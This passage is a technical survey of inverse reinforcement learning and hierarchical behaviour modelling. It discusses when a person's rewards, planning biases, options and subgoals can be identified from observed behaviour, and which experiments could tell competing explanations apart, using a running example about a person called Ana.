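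If we reverse the sign of the reward in the true pair and have the planner reverse it back before planning, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by only a few symbols. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Ana wants to reach the bakery or wants to avoid it but plans very badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a less artificial example of opposite rewards. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want Bob to win this hand, because she hopes to charm him, and think, based on his confident play, that his hand is better.

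### Why more environments do not help

If a demonstrator always acts optimally, an observer can remove most of the ambiguity about the reward by watching the same person under every possible set of dynamics. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when the planner is unknown. We can see why by treating the environment as part of the state, which makes Ana's behaviour in a hundred kitchens one large policy. The same one-line proof applies to that policy, except that the planner whose output doesn't depend on the reward now contains a script for each kitchen.

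Shah and colleagues point out that such solutions depend partly on letting the planner behave arbitrarily in each new environment. Requiring one simple planning method for all similar environments rules out many of these solutions. The mirror-image solution remains, because minimising the reversed reward is one simple method that applies in every environment.

### Is the true explanation more complex?

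Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but they only conjecture that the true pair is further away. They give three reasons. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of every human bias, including how much more irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of questions, so any particular division into planner and reward seems to need information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Finally, nobody has found a simple way to make the division, despite centuries of trying.

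One can object that these reasons show that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. That program might compute what Ana wants and then plan how to get it. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain the true pair to produce her policy, so they would be slightly longer. A similar argument would also seem to count against simplicity in physics, where we could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that happens.

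The objection weakens the conjecture, but it doesn't show that choosing the simplest pair works. Even if the true pair were the shortest, it would be only a few symbols shorter than its mirror image and the degenerate pairs. A small change in the description language could reverse that difference, as with the two grammars for Ana's tea round. Also, physicists who only want to predict events can accept any division between laws and initial conditions that predicts them correctly, whereas an assistant has to identify the reward to know what to help with.

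Measuring complexity differently doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the script with zero reward remains among the simplest pairs even if we also count running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but we could get around this requirement by using one of them in half of the states and another in the rest.

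### When the planner must be a hierarchy of options

These theorems allow any planner, whereas Cundy and Filan assume one that chooses noisily among options according to their value. How much ambiguity remains depends on which options we permit.

If we permit any options, a hierarchy of them can reproduce almost any behaviour under almost any reward. Suppose Ana has an option that follows a fixed script for the whole morning, and we add many versions of it that differ only in what they would do in places she never visits. Because she chooses noisily among her options, each added version raises the chance that she follows the script. With enough versions, that chance comes as close to 100% as we like, even if another option is much better for her.

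The bakery example shows the same effect. The routine gives Ana a second way of choosing the bridge, which doubles the weight of the longer route, exactly as if the route were worth an extra $\ln 2\approx0.69$ minutes to her. Watching her on mornings when roadworks slow the lane would not separate the routine from the liking, because both explanations would still predict the same percentages. A trip that crosses the bridge from somewhere she has no practised routine could separate them, which is an advantage over the unrestricted case.

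As in flat inverse reinforcement learning, if Ana's choices depend only on her current state and every action has a nonzero probability, there is always a reward for which a planner without routines, choosing street by street, behaves exactly as she does. A hierarchy can be detected from her behaviour only if her choices depend on more than her current state, as they did when she kept stirring in the same direction.

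In the taxi experiment, the assumptions excluded all the degenerate pairs before the first trip. The options had to be shortest routes to particular cells, so none could be a script for the whole task. The reward could vary only in which cells were free, so it could not reward the driver for each recorded action. Finally, $\beta$ had to be positive. If it could be negative, reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the reward would produce another pair with the same choice probabilities.

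### Learning the planner from data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions, not drawn from observation, about what people want or what counts as rational. They note that people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, and infer that people must share such assumptions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much an observer needs to assume. They simulated 12 demonstrators in small mazes. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged risks. A neural network learned how each demonstrator turned rewards into actions. In one version, they first trained it on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. In another, they withheld the rewards and first trained it to imitate an optimal planner, assuming that the demonstrator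 was close to optimal.

The researchers scored each inferred reward by letting an optimal planner pursue it and measuring how much of the true reward the planner earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls moved. The last two columns are for the demonstrator that planned optimally.

| Method | True reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | True reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
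|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume noisy planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method with the fewest assumptions predicted actions best but inferred a nearly useless reward. We would expect this from the theorem, because errors in the planner and the reward can cancel out. Predictive accuracy, even in new mazes, therefore couldn't show which method had found the right reward.

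Both kinds of assumption helped a great deal, but the inferred reward was worse when the planner had to be learned. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact model of the optimal demonstrator, the inferred reward earned 98.1% of the maximum. An observer who knows how a person plans should use that knowledge, even if the person is irrational. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person always moves away from a hole, whatever the rewards on the other side, while an optimist takes the risk to reach the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism therefore learns which reward is larger.

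### Recent work on imperfect planners

The usual solution is still to assume a planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning and find that both fields infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward. Both use the same formula for choice probabilities, although economists attribute the randomness to passing tastes and machine-learning researchers attribute it to a preference for random choices. If Ana takes the lane one day and the bridge the next, we can't tell from the formula whether her tastes changed. Even with a fixed planner, demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* confirms.

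Assuming a planner is risky. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models of behaviour as misspecified in most applications, and studies how much misspecification reward inference can tolerate. Some researchers therefore model particular limitations of the demonstrator. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate from people's actions which objects they tend to notice or overlook. They tested the method on simulated agents in real driving scenarios.

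One can also replace the planner with a limit on how badly the demonstrator performs. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of optimal by no more than a declared amount. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set. They prove that if the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough, the set can come close to the set of rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator, even if none of them is nearly optimal. However, a reward that is the same everywhere always stays in the set, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

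The declared limit also has to be right. If Ana wants only to arrive soon, her routine makes her trips an average of 0.42 minutes longer than necessary. A limit above that keeps both the routine and the liking for the bridge as possible explanations. A lower limit would exclude the reward "arrive soon", even if it were the true one.

The closest recent counterpart to Cundy and Filan's approach is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which infers one reward together with how far ahead people plan, allowing that distance to change from moment to moment. The 2026 study used recordings of 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. On new episodes, the method's most probable action matched the person's 65% of the time for crossing and 72% for overtaking, compared with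 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

A program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward did better still, at 69% and 79%. The new and standard methods inferred similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, but nobody knows the participants' true rewards. On the motorway, estimates of how planning depth changed near another car agreed only weakly between training runs. The model's planners differ only in how far ahead they look, so it cannot represent a practised routine. Ana's walks past the station would have to appear as short-sightedness or as a liking for the route.

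*SPLASH!* (2025) avoids part of the problem by recording which option the demonstrator chooses at each point, instead of only the low-level actions. The observer no longer has to guess whether Ana started "walk to the station" or chose each street separately, but still has to work out why she made that choice.

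## Under what assumptions can a decomposition provably be recovered?

Several theorems show that recordings can determine hidden sub-behaviours, even if the observer never sees which one the demonstrator is following. Each theorem assumes a restricted family of explanations and proves that any two that predict the same recordings differ only in harmless ways. The recordings then identify one explanation in the family, but they can't show that the family contains the correct one. The value of each theorem therefore depends on whether someone like Ana would satisfy its assumptions.

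### Fitting options to one long recording

Zhang and Paschalidis proved what they believe is the first guarantee for an algorithm that learns options from states and actions alone. Their algorithm, expectation-maximisation, uses its current parameters to estimate which option was running at each moment and when options stopped. It then chooses the parameters that best fit those estimates, and repeats both steps.

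The theorem assumes correct specification. Ana must follow options of the assumed form, and the observer must know how many there are and the formula for their policies, except for some numbers in it. Zhang and Paschalidis also add "failures" to the options model. Whenever an option continues, there is a small known probability $\zeta$ that an option drawn at random takes its place. While filling the kettle, Ana might start rinsing a mug without having decided to. Failures are a mathematical convenience. They ensure that any option could be running at the next step, which makes it easier to prove that the distant past stops mattering. Zhang and Paschalidis think a similar proof might work for ordinary options.

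Failures don't remove the two-option ambiguity between stopping and choosing. If $\zeta$ is 0.1, Ana's stirring still has an even explanation, in which both options stop with probability 1/3, and an uneven one, in which they stop with probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.75. Some other assumption has to rule out such pairs. One assumption is called "identifiability", but it only requires each maximisation step to have a single clear answer. Both explanations can meet it, because once the algorithm has estimated how often each option stopped and what came next, only one set of probabilities fits those estimates best.

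The condition that does exclude nearby explanations that fit equally well requires each round of the algorithm, given unlimited data, to multiply the distance to the true parameters by at most $\kappa < 1$. If such an explanation existed, the algorithm would stay there once it arrived, and the distance would not shrink.

If the algorithm starts close enough to the truth and the recording is long enough, then with high probability its error after $n$ rounds is at most

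$$\kappa^n\times(\text{initial error})+\frac{\Delta}{1-\kappa}$$

$\Delta$ bounds how much the result of a round that uses the actual recording can differ from that of one that uses unlimited data. The first term shrinks toward zero, so the estimate ends up inside a ball around the true parameters, with radius 0.1 when $\kappa=0.9$ and $\Delta=0.01$. With longer recordings, $\Delta$ can be smaller, which makes the ball smaller.

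Zhang and Paschalidis acknowledge that $\kappa$ is hard to calculate for realistic policies, and they could not verify the condition even in their four-state example. The three true parameters in that example were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the algorithm started 0.1 below each. Across 50 simulated recordings, the average error fell quickly at first, and longer recordings gave better estimates. After about 300 rounds, the average error rose slightly because the algorithm settled on a wrong answer for some recordings.

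### Recovering regimes from movement

Other theorems don't need a good starting guess, because they concern the distribution of the recordings rather than an algorithm. Suppose a sensor records the position of Ana's hand. In a switching dynamical system, a hidden switch selects one of several regimes at each step. Each regime is a rule for how the hand moves, such as "towards the kettle" or "towards the mug". In *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023) study regimes in which the next position has a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread depend on the current position.

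Any two regimes must give different distributions of the starting position, and different distributions of the next position from at least one current position. The mean and spread of the next position must also be analytic functions of the current position. These are smooth functions whose values in any small area determine their values everywhere, so two regimes that differ anywhere differ almost everywhere. Under these conditions, the recorded positions determine the number of regimes, how the hand moves in each, and the probability of every sequence of regimes, up to relabelling. If the switches follow a stationary Markov chain, the recorded positions also determine the probability of switching from any regime to any other.

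In their proof, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues treat every possible sequence of regimes as a separate source of recordings. Three regimes and ten steps give 59,049 sequences, each with its own distribution over paths. They prove that none of these distributions is a weighted sum of the others, so only one set of weights can produce the observed mixture.

In this model, switches don't depend on the hand's position, so a regime can't end because the hand has reached the kettle. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by letting the probability of each switch depend on the previous position. It also allows the position to be hidden, for example when the observer has a video instead of coordinates.

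Two of the paper's conditions ensure that an observer can tell from the recent past which regime is running. The first, sticky switching, requires that in some region every regime continues with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is less than one half. The second, separation, requires each regime to have a path through that region on which every movement is more than $(1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$ times as probable under that regime as under any other. If regimes continue at least 80% of the time, this factor must exceed 1.5. The paths must all end at the same point and be long enough to make the observer more than 50% sure of the regime. The paper's example is a ball that bounces around a box with one of four velocities. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but a few earlier frames do.

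Because the paths end at the same point, the predictions for the next position differ only in how much weight each regime gets. The regimes of any other model with the same fit must therefore be weighted sums of the true ones, possibly with negative weights. A further condition rules out negative weights. Roughly, each regime must have the widest spread in at least one direction, with an extra requirement for ties. Far out in that direction, the regime outweighs all the others, so subtracting it would produce negative probabilities. Applying this argument to both models shows that their regimes can differ only in how they are labelled.

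The hidden positions can be recovered only up to an affine transformation, such as a shift, a rotation or a stretch. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues prove that the regimes and the switching rule are then identifiable up to relabelling. If the observer knows the number of regimes, the switching rule may change abruptly, as when Ana stops filling the kettle the moment it is full. If the number is unknown, the theorem for the hidden positions requires the switching probabilities to be analytic, which excludes abrupt changes. An observer who believes that options end sharply at their subgoals would therefore have to know the number of regimes in advance.

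Even a complete switching rule gives only the probability that one regime follows another. It doesn't separate the probability of stopping the current regime from the probability of choosing the next one, so both explanations of Ana's stirring remain possible.

### Modelling how long each segment lasts

Hidden semi-Markov models, which give each state its own distribution of durations and don't let it follow itself, avoid that question. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* proves that such a model is identifiable up to relabelling if four main conditions hold:

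- The observer knows the number of states.
- Different states produce different distributions of observations, and any state may come first.
- Every recording starts at the moment when a new segment starts.
- The durations that fit within the longest recording are enough to determine each state's whole distribution of durations.

The first observations across recordings determine what each state looks like and how often it comes first. Because the states' observation distributions are linearly independent, the recordings then determine the probability of every hidden sequence. Dividing these probabilities gives the probability of each spell length and of each transition. Suppose half of Ana's recordings start with stirring, 10% start with exactly three turns of stirring, and 4% start with exactly three turns followed by a tap of the spoon. Then a spell of stirring lasts three turns with probability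 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and after such a spell she taps with probability 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. If the camera starts in the middle of a spell, it records only the rest of that spell, and the theorem may not apply.

The model doesn't include a scene for Ana to act on. Her observations depend only on the hidden state, and the time she spends filling the kettle can't depend on how much water is already in it. The paper also warns that an apparent effect of duration may come from transition probabilities that change over time.

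Its simulations show that a wrong assumption about the observations can make the segmentation much less accurate, even when the assumptions about the hidden states are right. The researchers gave each method the true number of states and compared its labels with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On clean data, an ordinary hidden Markov model with Gaussian observations scored 0.97. When 15% of the observations were atypical, it scored 0.44, while a version that allowed for atypical observations scored 0.96.

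### Learning from people who behave differently

Comparing several people can provide information that no single person's recordings contain. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* proves this for recordings that show states but not actions. Suppose the camera photographs the scene before and after each of Ana's actions, and her spoon ends up in the mug half the time. The paper's counterexample gives two explanations for this result, each with two hidden actions that she chooses equally often.

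| | Spoon in mug after action 1 | Spoon in mug after action 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Second explanation | 75% | 25% | 50% |

The explanations disagree about what the actions do, so they are not relabellings of each other. Suppose Ana's flatmates, Ben and Cleo, can take the same two actions. If Ben's spoon always ends up in the mug and Cleo's never does, the second explanation is wrong, because no mixture of 75% and 25% gives 100% or 0%.

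The theorem requires the demonstrators' policies to be "sufficiently scattered", which implies that, in every state and for every action, at least one demonstrator never takes that action. If there are only two actions, then in each state one demonstrator must always take the first and another must always take the second. The observer then chooses the explanation that fits and in which the actions' effects span the smallest volume, meaning roughly that the effects differ as little as possible.

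This rule can go wrong if people are less consistent. If Ben's spoon ends up in the mug 75% of the time and Cleo's 25%, both explanations fit again. Either each action always has the same effect and both people vary their choices, or the effects are uncertain and each person always does the same thing. The rule selects the second explanation even when the first is true.

The observer must also know the number of actions and have at least as many demonstrators. No action's effects may be a weighted sum of the other actions' effects. A person's identity may affect the next state only through the choice of action, so the theorem would not apply if Ben were clumsier than Cleo at the same action. Under these conditions, the data determine the actions' effects and everyone's policies, except that the actions' labels could be swapped differently in each state. If the states form a connected space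 and the effects vary continuously across it, any swap must be the same in every state, and a few recordings with labelled actions then show which label belongs to which action.

The same algebra could help with options, with options in place of actions and actions in place of outcomes. Recordings of Ana alone can't show whether her two options start with the kettle 100% and 0% of the time or 80% and 20%. Adding recordings of a flatmate who always started with the kettle would rule out the second pair, provided that the flatmate had the same two options and each recording began with a fresh choice. This would reveal the options' policies at the start of a recording, but not where one option ends and the next begins later on.

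### Subgoals as selections

Qiu and colleagues instead ask how a subgoal is causally related to states and actions. They compare three causal graphs, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another.

| Role of the hidden variable | Arrows | Example | State and action once we fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Hidden variable → state and action | The weather affects both where Ana is and what she does | Independent |
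| Intermediate | State → hidden variable → action | Ana sees an empty kettle, feels thirsty and fetches water | Independent |
| Selection | State and action → hidden variable | Where Ana is and what she does determine whether she gets tea | Dependent |

The last row differs because the hidden variable is an effect. If we look only at mornings when Ana succeeded in making tea, we can use where she stood to infer something about what she did there. Qiu and colleagues argue that demonstrations are like this because they contain the states and actions that led to a subgoal.

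Three predictions test whether a subgoal is a selection. If it is, the state and action should remain dependent once we fix the subgoal. The current subgoal should also give information about the next action even when we know the next subgoal. Finally, it should give no further information about the next state once we know the current state and action. Under assumptions that include faithfulness, the first prediction is sufficient to identify a selection, and the first two together are necessary and sufficient. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only when the graph requires it.

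Independence tests on coloured sequences gave p-values of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.99, as predicted. Testing each time step separately in 100 simulated drives along two crossing paths gave p-values of 0.00, 0.0000001 and 0.40.

These tests require a value for the subgoal at every step, but nobody can observe subgoals. For the coloured sequences, the researchers generated the subgoals themselves. They don't explain where the subgoal values in the driving test came from. An observer of Ana would first have to infer her subgoals, for example by fitting one of the models above, and the tests would then describe the role of whatever variable that model produced.

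The tests can also mistake an ordinary option for a selection, because none of the three graphs has an arrow directly from state to action. The options model has one, since an option's policy chooses an action according to the state. The state and action therefore remain dependent when we fix the option, and the other two predictions also hold, even though the option helps cause the action and is not an effect of it. The coloured sequences also have this arrow, because each action is the difference between the state and the subgoal. The tests therefore identify the best of three candidate roles, assuming there is no direct arrow from state to action.

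Qiu and colleagues then define subtasks as the smallest set of options that can generate every piece of the recordings, with a different option wherever the same state requires a different policy. This limits the number of options but doesn't determine the boundaries between them. Suppose Ana walks from the door to the table, then turns left to the kettle on some mornings and right to the fridge on others. She needs two options because she does two different things at the table. They could be "door to kettle" and "door to fridge", with no boundary on the way. Alternatively, the first option could take her to the table and stop. She would then choose it again to reach the kettle or choose the second option to reach the fridge. Both explanations use two options, but only the latter has a boundary at the table.

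To find subtasks in practice, they use a form of matrix factorisation that rebuilds the recordings from a few short patterns and a list of when each pattern starts. They describe two ambiguities, patterns that overlap and patterns that are too finely divided, and add a penalty against each. On the coloured sequences, the method's boundary F1 was 0.99, compared with 0.90 to 0.91 for LOVE. However, they had given it the correct number of patterns and set the maximum pattern length to three steps, the length of a block. In the driving data, the method divided each drive into three parts at the two places where the paths crossed. It needed at least three parts to cover a drive, because the drives lasted about 110 steps and a pattern could cover at most 40.

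The main experiment used a simulated kitchen. In some demonstrations, a robot moved the kettle, switched on the bottom burner and then the top burner, and opened a sliding cabinet. In others, it opened the microwave, switched on the same two burners and opened a hinged cabinet. The robot then had to perform new combinations, such as moving the kettle, switching on both burners and opening the hinged cabinet. Qiu and colleagues' method earned more reward than three other hierarchical methods, and it also outperformed them when the new task had five steps instead of four.

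These results show that the learned subtasks were useful, but the demonstrations could not have determined them uniquely. The robot always operated the two burners one after the other, so the recordings don't show whether this is one subtask or two. The researchers set the number of subtasks to five, although the two demonstrated tasks together contain six different manipulations. If the recorded state shows which object the robot moved first, even two long options, one for each task, would satisfy the definition.

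### Would a person meet the assumptions?

Some of the assumptions are reasonable for people. Ana usually continues what she is doing, as sticky switching requires, and filling a kettle looks different from stirring tea. But each result has at least one condition that she could easily violate.

| Result | Condition | How Ana might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Paschalidis | Every option has some chance of stopping, and of continuing, in every state | She always stops filling a full kettle |
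| Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2023 | The next position has a Gaussian distribution in each regime | From the same spot, she may go round either side of the table |
| Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026 | Every regime can occur almost everywhere | She can fill the kettle only at the tap |
| Hidden semi-Markov model | The duration of a segment doesn't affect what comes next | After stirring for a long time, she is more likely to taste the tea |
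| Demonstrator diversity | For every action, someone never takes it | She and her flatmates all do a little of everything |
| Qiu and colleagues | The state has no direct influence on the action | She steps round a puddle whatever her subgoal is |

An observer can't simply combine the theorems, because some of their conditions conflict. Zhang and Paschalidis require every action to have a positive probability, while the diversity theorem requires people who never take certain actions. Zhang and Paschalidis also assume that the process has already settled into its long-run pattern when recording starts, while the semi-Markov theorem requires each recording to start with a new segment.

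Researchers who study animals have questioned dividing behaviour into labelled segments. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) object that models based on hidden Markov models usually assign one label at a time and often make restrictive assumptions, such as linear or Markovian dynamics. A mouse may turn while grooming its side, and it may change gradually from one activity to another. Their method describes behaviour as a mixture of "motifs" whose weights can change smoothly over time.

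This criticism is compatible with the theorems. Without constraints, hidden Markov models with different numbers of states can produce the same observations, so their hidden structure is not identifiable in general. The theorems give constraints under which it is, and Wang and colleagues doubt that real behaviour satisfies such constraints. If Ana stirs her tea while turning towards the fridge, a model that allows only one option at a time may have a unique best fit and still be wrong.

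Recovering motifs from a mixture also requires constraints. In Wang and colleagues' model, the long-run value of an action is a weighted sum of motifs, and the values determine the policy. Giving "groom" a weight of 2 and "turn" a weight of 1 produces the same sum as giving "groom and turn" and "groom" a weight of 1 each, so behaviour alone can't show which pair of motifs the mouse uses.

### Is there a theorem for more than one hidden level?

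None of these theorems recovers options inside other options. Zhang and Paschalidis use one level of options below the high-level policy, and the switching and semi-Markov models have one layer of discrete hidden states. Qiu and colleagues prove that their first test remains valid if subgoals serve higher subgoals, as walking to the door serves a journey to New York. However, the test doesn't identify the higher subgoals or how many levels they form.

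Hierarchies reuse their parts, which is the first obstacle to flattening a hierarchy, recovering the flat version with one of these theorems and then reconstructing the levels. If making tea and making coffee both include "add sugar", the flat version has two hidden states with identical behaviour, one for each drink. The switching and semi-Markov theorems require different hidden states to behave differently, so they exclude this case.

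Ana's larger options "mix the tea" and "clean the spoon" share no parts. But even if the observer knows exactly when each smaller option stops and which one comes next, the same ambiguity between stopping and choosing remains for the larger options. Suppose the recordings show that whenever a smaller option stops, there is a 5% chance of moving from stirring to tapping or wiping, and the same chance of moving back. This would happen if both larger options stopped 10% of the time and each was equally likely to be chosen next. It would also happen if "mix the tea" stopped about 7% of the time and "clean the spoon" 20%, with "clean the spoon" chosen next three times out of four.

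The closest positive result, by Hsu and colleagues, covers restricted grammars with nested phrases. It requires the two parts of a phrase to have independent types and all tree shapes to be equally likely. Ana's routines probably satisfy neither condition. Her next step after filling the kettle depends on what she has just done and on the state of the kitchen, and the grammars have no equivalent of that state.

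## Which further observations would rule explanations out, and what if some remain?

An observer who can't justify the assumptions of these theorems can look for new evidence instead, but it helps only if the remaining explanations predict different results. Even then, finding the right one among $N$ equally likely candidates takes at least $\log_2 N$ yes-or-no answers on average, which is 19 for the 524,288 possible lists of subgoals on a shortest route of 20 moves.

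### Changing where Ana starts and stops

Ana's ten identical walks from (0,0) to (2,2) left four likely lists of subgoals, all of which include the corner at (2,0). An eleventh recording of the same walk would do almost nothing to narrow these down, but the answers to two well-chosen yes-or-no questions could show whether (1,0) and (2,1) are subgoals too.

We can find out whether (1,0) is one of Ana's subgoals by asking her to start at the corner, (2,0). If it is, she steps back to (1,0), returns to the corner and then goes up. Otherwise she goes straight up. We can't find out whether (2,1) is a subgoal by changing the start, because wherever Ana starts, she goes to the corner, and the only shortest path from there to (2,2) crosses (2,1) either way. We have to move the end instead, for example to (3,0), on the other side of the corner.

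| Subgoals before the end | From (2,0) to (2,2) | From (0,0) to (3,0) | From (2,0) to (3,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 2 moves | 3 moves | 1 move |
| (1,0), (2,0) | 4 moves | 3 moves | 3 moves, left first |
| (2,0), (2,1) | 2 moves | 5 moves | 3 moves, up first |
| (1,0), (2,0), (2,1) | 4 moves | 5 moves | 5 moves |

Changing both the start and the end distinguishes all four lists in a single walk, because the walk then has four possible results instead of two.

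Repeating the walk was still the right way to test whether the corner is a subgoal. If (1,0) and (2,1) are both subgoals, Ana passes through the corner by chance on half her walks between them, wherever she starts and ends, so only repeated walks can show that she goes through it every time. More demonstrations of the same task can therefore separate explanations that predict different frequencies, but separating those that predict the same frequencies requires changing the task.

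Ana has to pass through the door to reach the kettle, and an altered task can also test whether the door is a subgoal. If she starts on the kettle's side, she will go to the door first only if it is one.

### What varied environments reveal about rewards

Researchers have studied such experiments mostly for ordinary rewards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes a shortest path to a tile, *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or another tile, *y*, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to *x* allows. Adding walls can distinguish these explanations. In one altered grid, the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four steps away.

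If the observer can change the dynamics at will, a few environments are enough to estimate the rewards. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the partner state. Each choice shows which state of a pair is more rewarding, so each environment halves the candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds, the observer narrows down each state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

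For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 27 environments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles. The number is small because the observer sees what the agent would do in every state and can therefore answer hundreds of questions with each environment.

A real experimenter has less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One tile had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After a single maze, the largest error in any tile's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even with the best method they tried. After 25 randomly chosen mazes, it averaged 0.97. When the observer instead chose each maze to eliminate as many possible rewards as it could, the error fell to 0.27.

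Several demonstrators can also supply the variety, as the flatmates did for hidden actions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two people who share a reward function but have different discount factors or face different dynamics. Both follow an entropy-regularised optimal policy, so for each person $i$

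$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_i(a\mid s)+v_i(s)-\gamma_i\sum_{s'}T_i(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s')$$

where $T_i$ gives the transition probabilities and $v_i$ the unknown long-run value of each state. Since $r$ is the same for both, we can set the two right-hand sides equal. This gives one linear equation for every state and action.

In a kitchen with 1,000 states and five actions, there are 5,000 equations for 2,000 unknown values. They determine the reward up to an added constant if and only if their coefficient matrix has rank 1,999, one less than the number of unknowns. If both people have the same discount factor and dynamics, the rank is at most 1,000, however long we watch them. A modest difference can be enough. In a simulated grid with 100 tiles, the rank condition held when one person's moves went astray 40% of the time and the other's 20%. It also held when only their discount factors differed.

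But some rewards can't be identified no matter how many demonstrators we observe. Suppose Ana enjoys everything more on sunny mornings. Nothing she does affects the weather, so this preference never changes her choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions.

Even if several explanations remain, it may be possible to predict behaviour in a new environment. This is possible if and only if watching a demonstrator there would not constrain the reward any further. In a simulated grid with changing wind, observing four demonstrators who faced different wind patterns was enough to predict the best policy under a new pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous.

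The kind of experiment can matter more than the number of experiments. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studies the reverse problem of inferring the dynamics from optimal actions when the rewards are known. The optimal actions for every possible reward on states and actions do not determine the transition probabilities, but if rewards may also depend on the next state, the optimal actions determine those probabilities in every state that offers a choice of actions.

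### Choosing the next environment

Recent methods choose experiments as they go along, much as Shehab and colleagues chose pairs of histories that would distinguish between the remaining reward machines. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer pick one of several environments before each round of demonstrations. The method calculates how much a small change in the reward would alter the best behaviour in each environment. If a change would not alter the best behaviour in an environment, no number of demonstrations there can reveal it.

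The method first cycles through all the environments to estimate the reward roughly. It then picks the environment that would reveal the most about what is still uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the estimated reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

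An observer can also design the environment along with the question. *CRED* (2026) describes a robot that selects an environment, generates two paths through it and asks a person which is better. The same path may cross different terrain in different environments, so the choice of environment affects what the robot can learn about the person's reward from the answer.

The theorems assume that the reward stays fixed while the environment changes. Extending these results to subgoals would require Ana's list of subgoals and their order to stay fixed or, in an options model, her options' policies, their stopping rules and the high-level policy. Her way of planning would also have to be fixed and known, because observing her in more environments can't separate an unknown planner from an unknown reward.

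People's subgoals may not be so stable. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people choose subgoals partly to make planning easier. Someone who has never gone straight from work to the post office might first head for a familiar café on the way. If they started beyond the café, they would have no reason to go back to it. Similarly, Ana would step back to (1,0) if she had to pick up a cup there, but not if the tile was only a landmark. Seeing her go straight up would show that she doesn't need to visit (1,0) for its own sake, but not that she never used it to plan her original walk.

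### Interruptions, pauses and mistakes

Interrupting Ana partway can distinguish explanations that changing her starting point can't. Suppose a friend calls her over to (3,2) just after she has reached the corner. If her only remaining aim is (2,2), she gets there in one move. If (2,1) is also a subgoal, she needs three. The test works because she has already reached the corner and doesn't need to go back, provided she picks up where she left off. If she does return to the corner, she has restarted part of her list of subgoals.

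Interventions can also reveal boundaries that no amount of ordinary recording would. For example, if a friend asks Ana, while she is stirring anticlockwise, to choose clockwise at her next choice, the even and uneven explanations of her stirring predict different responses. About 12 to 14 such requests would typically make the true explanation 100 times as likely as the other, assuming she complies and the request itself doesn't make her stop.

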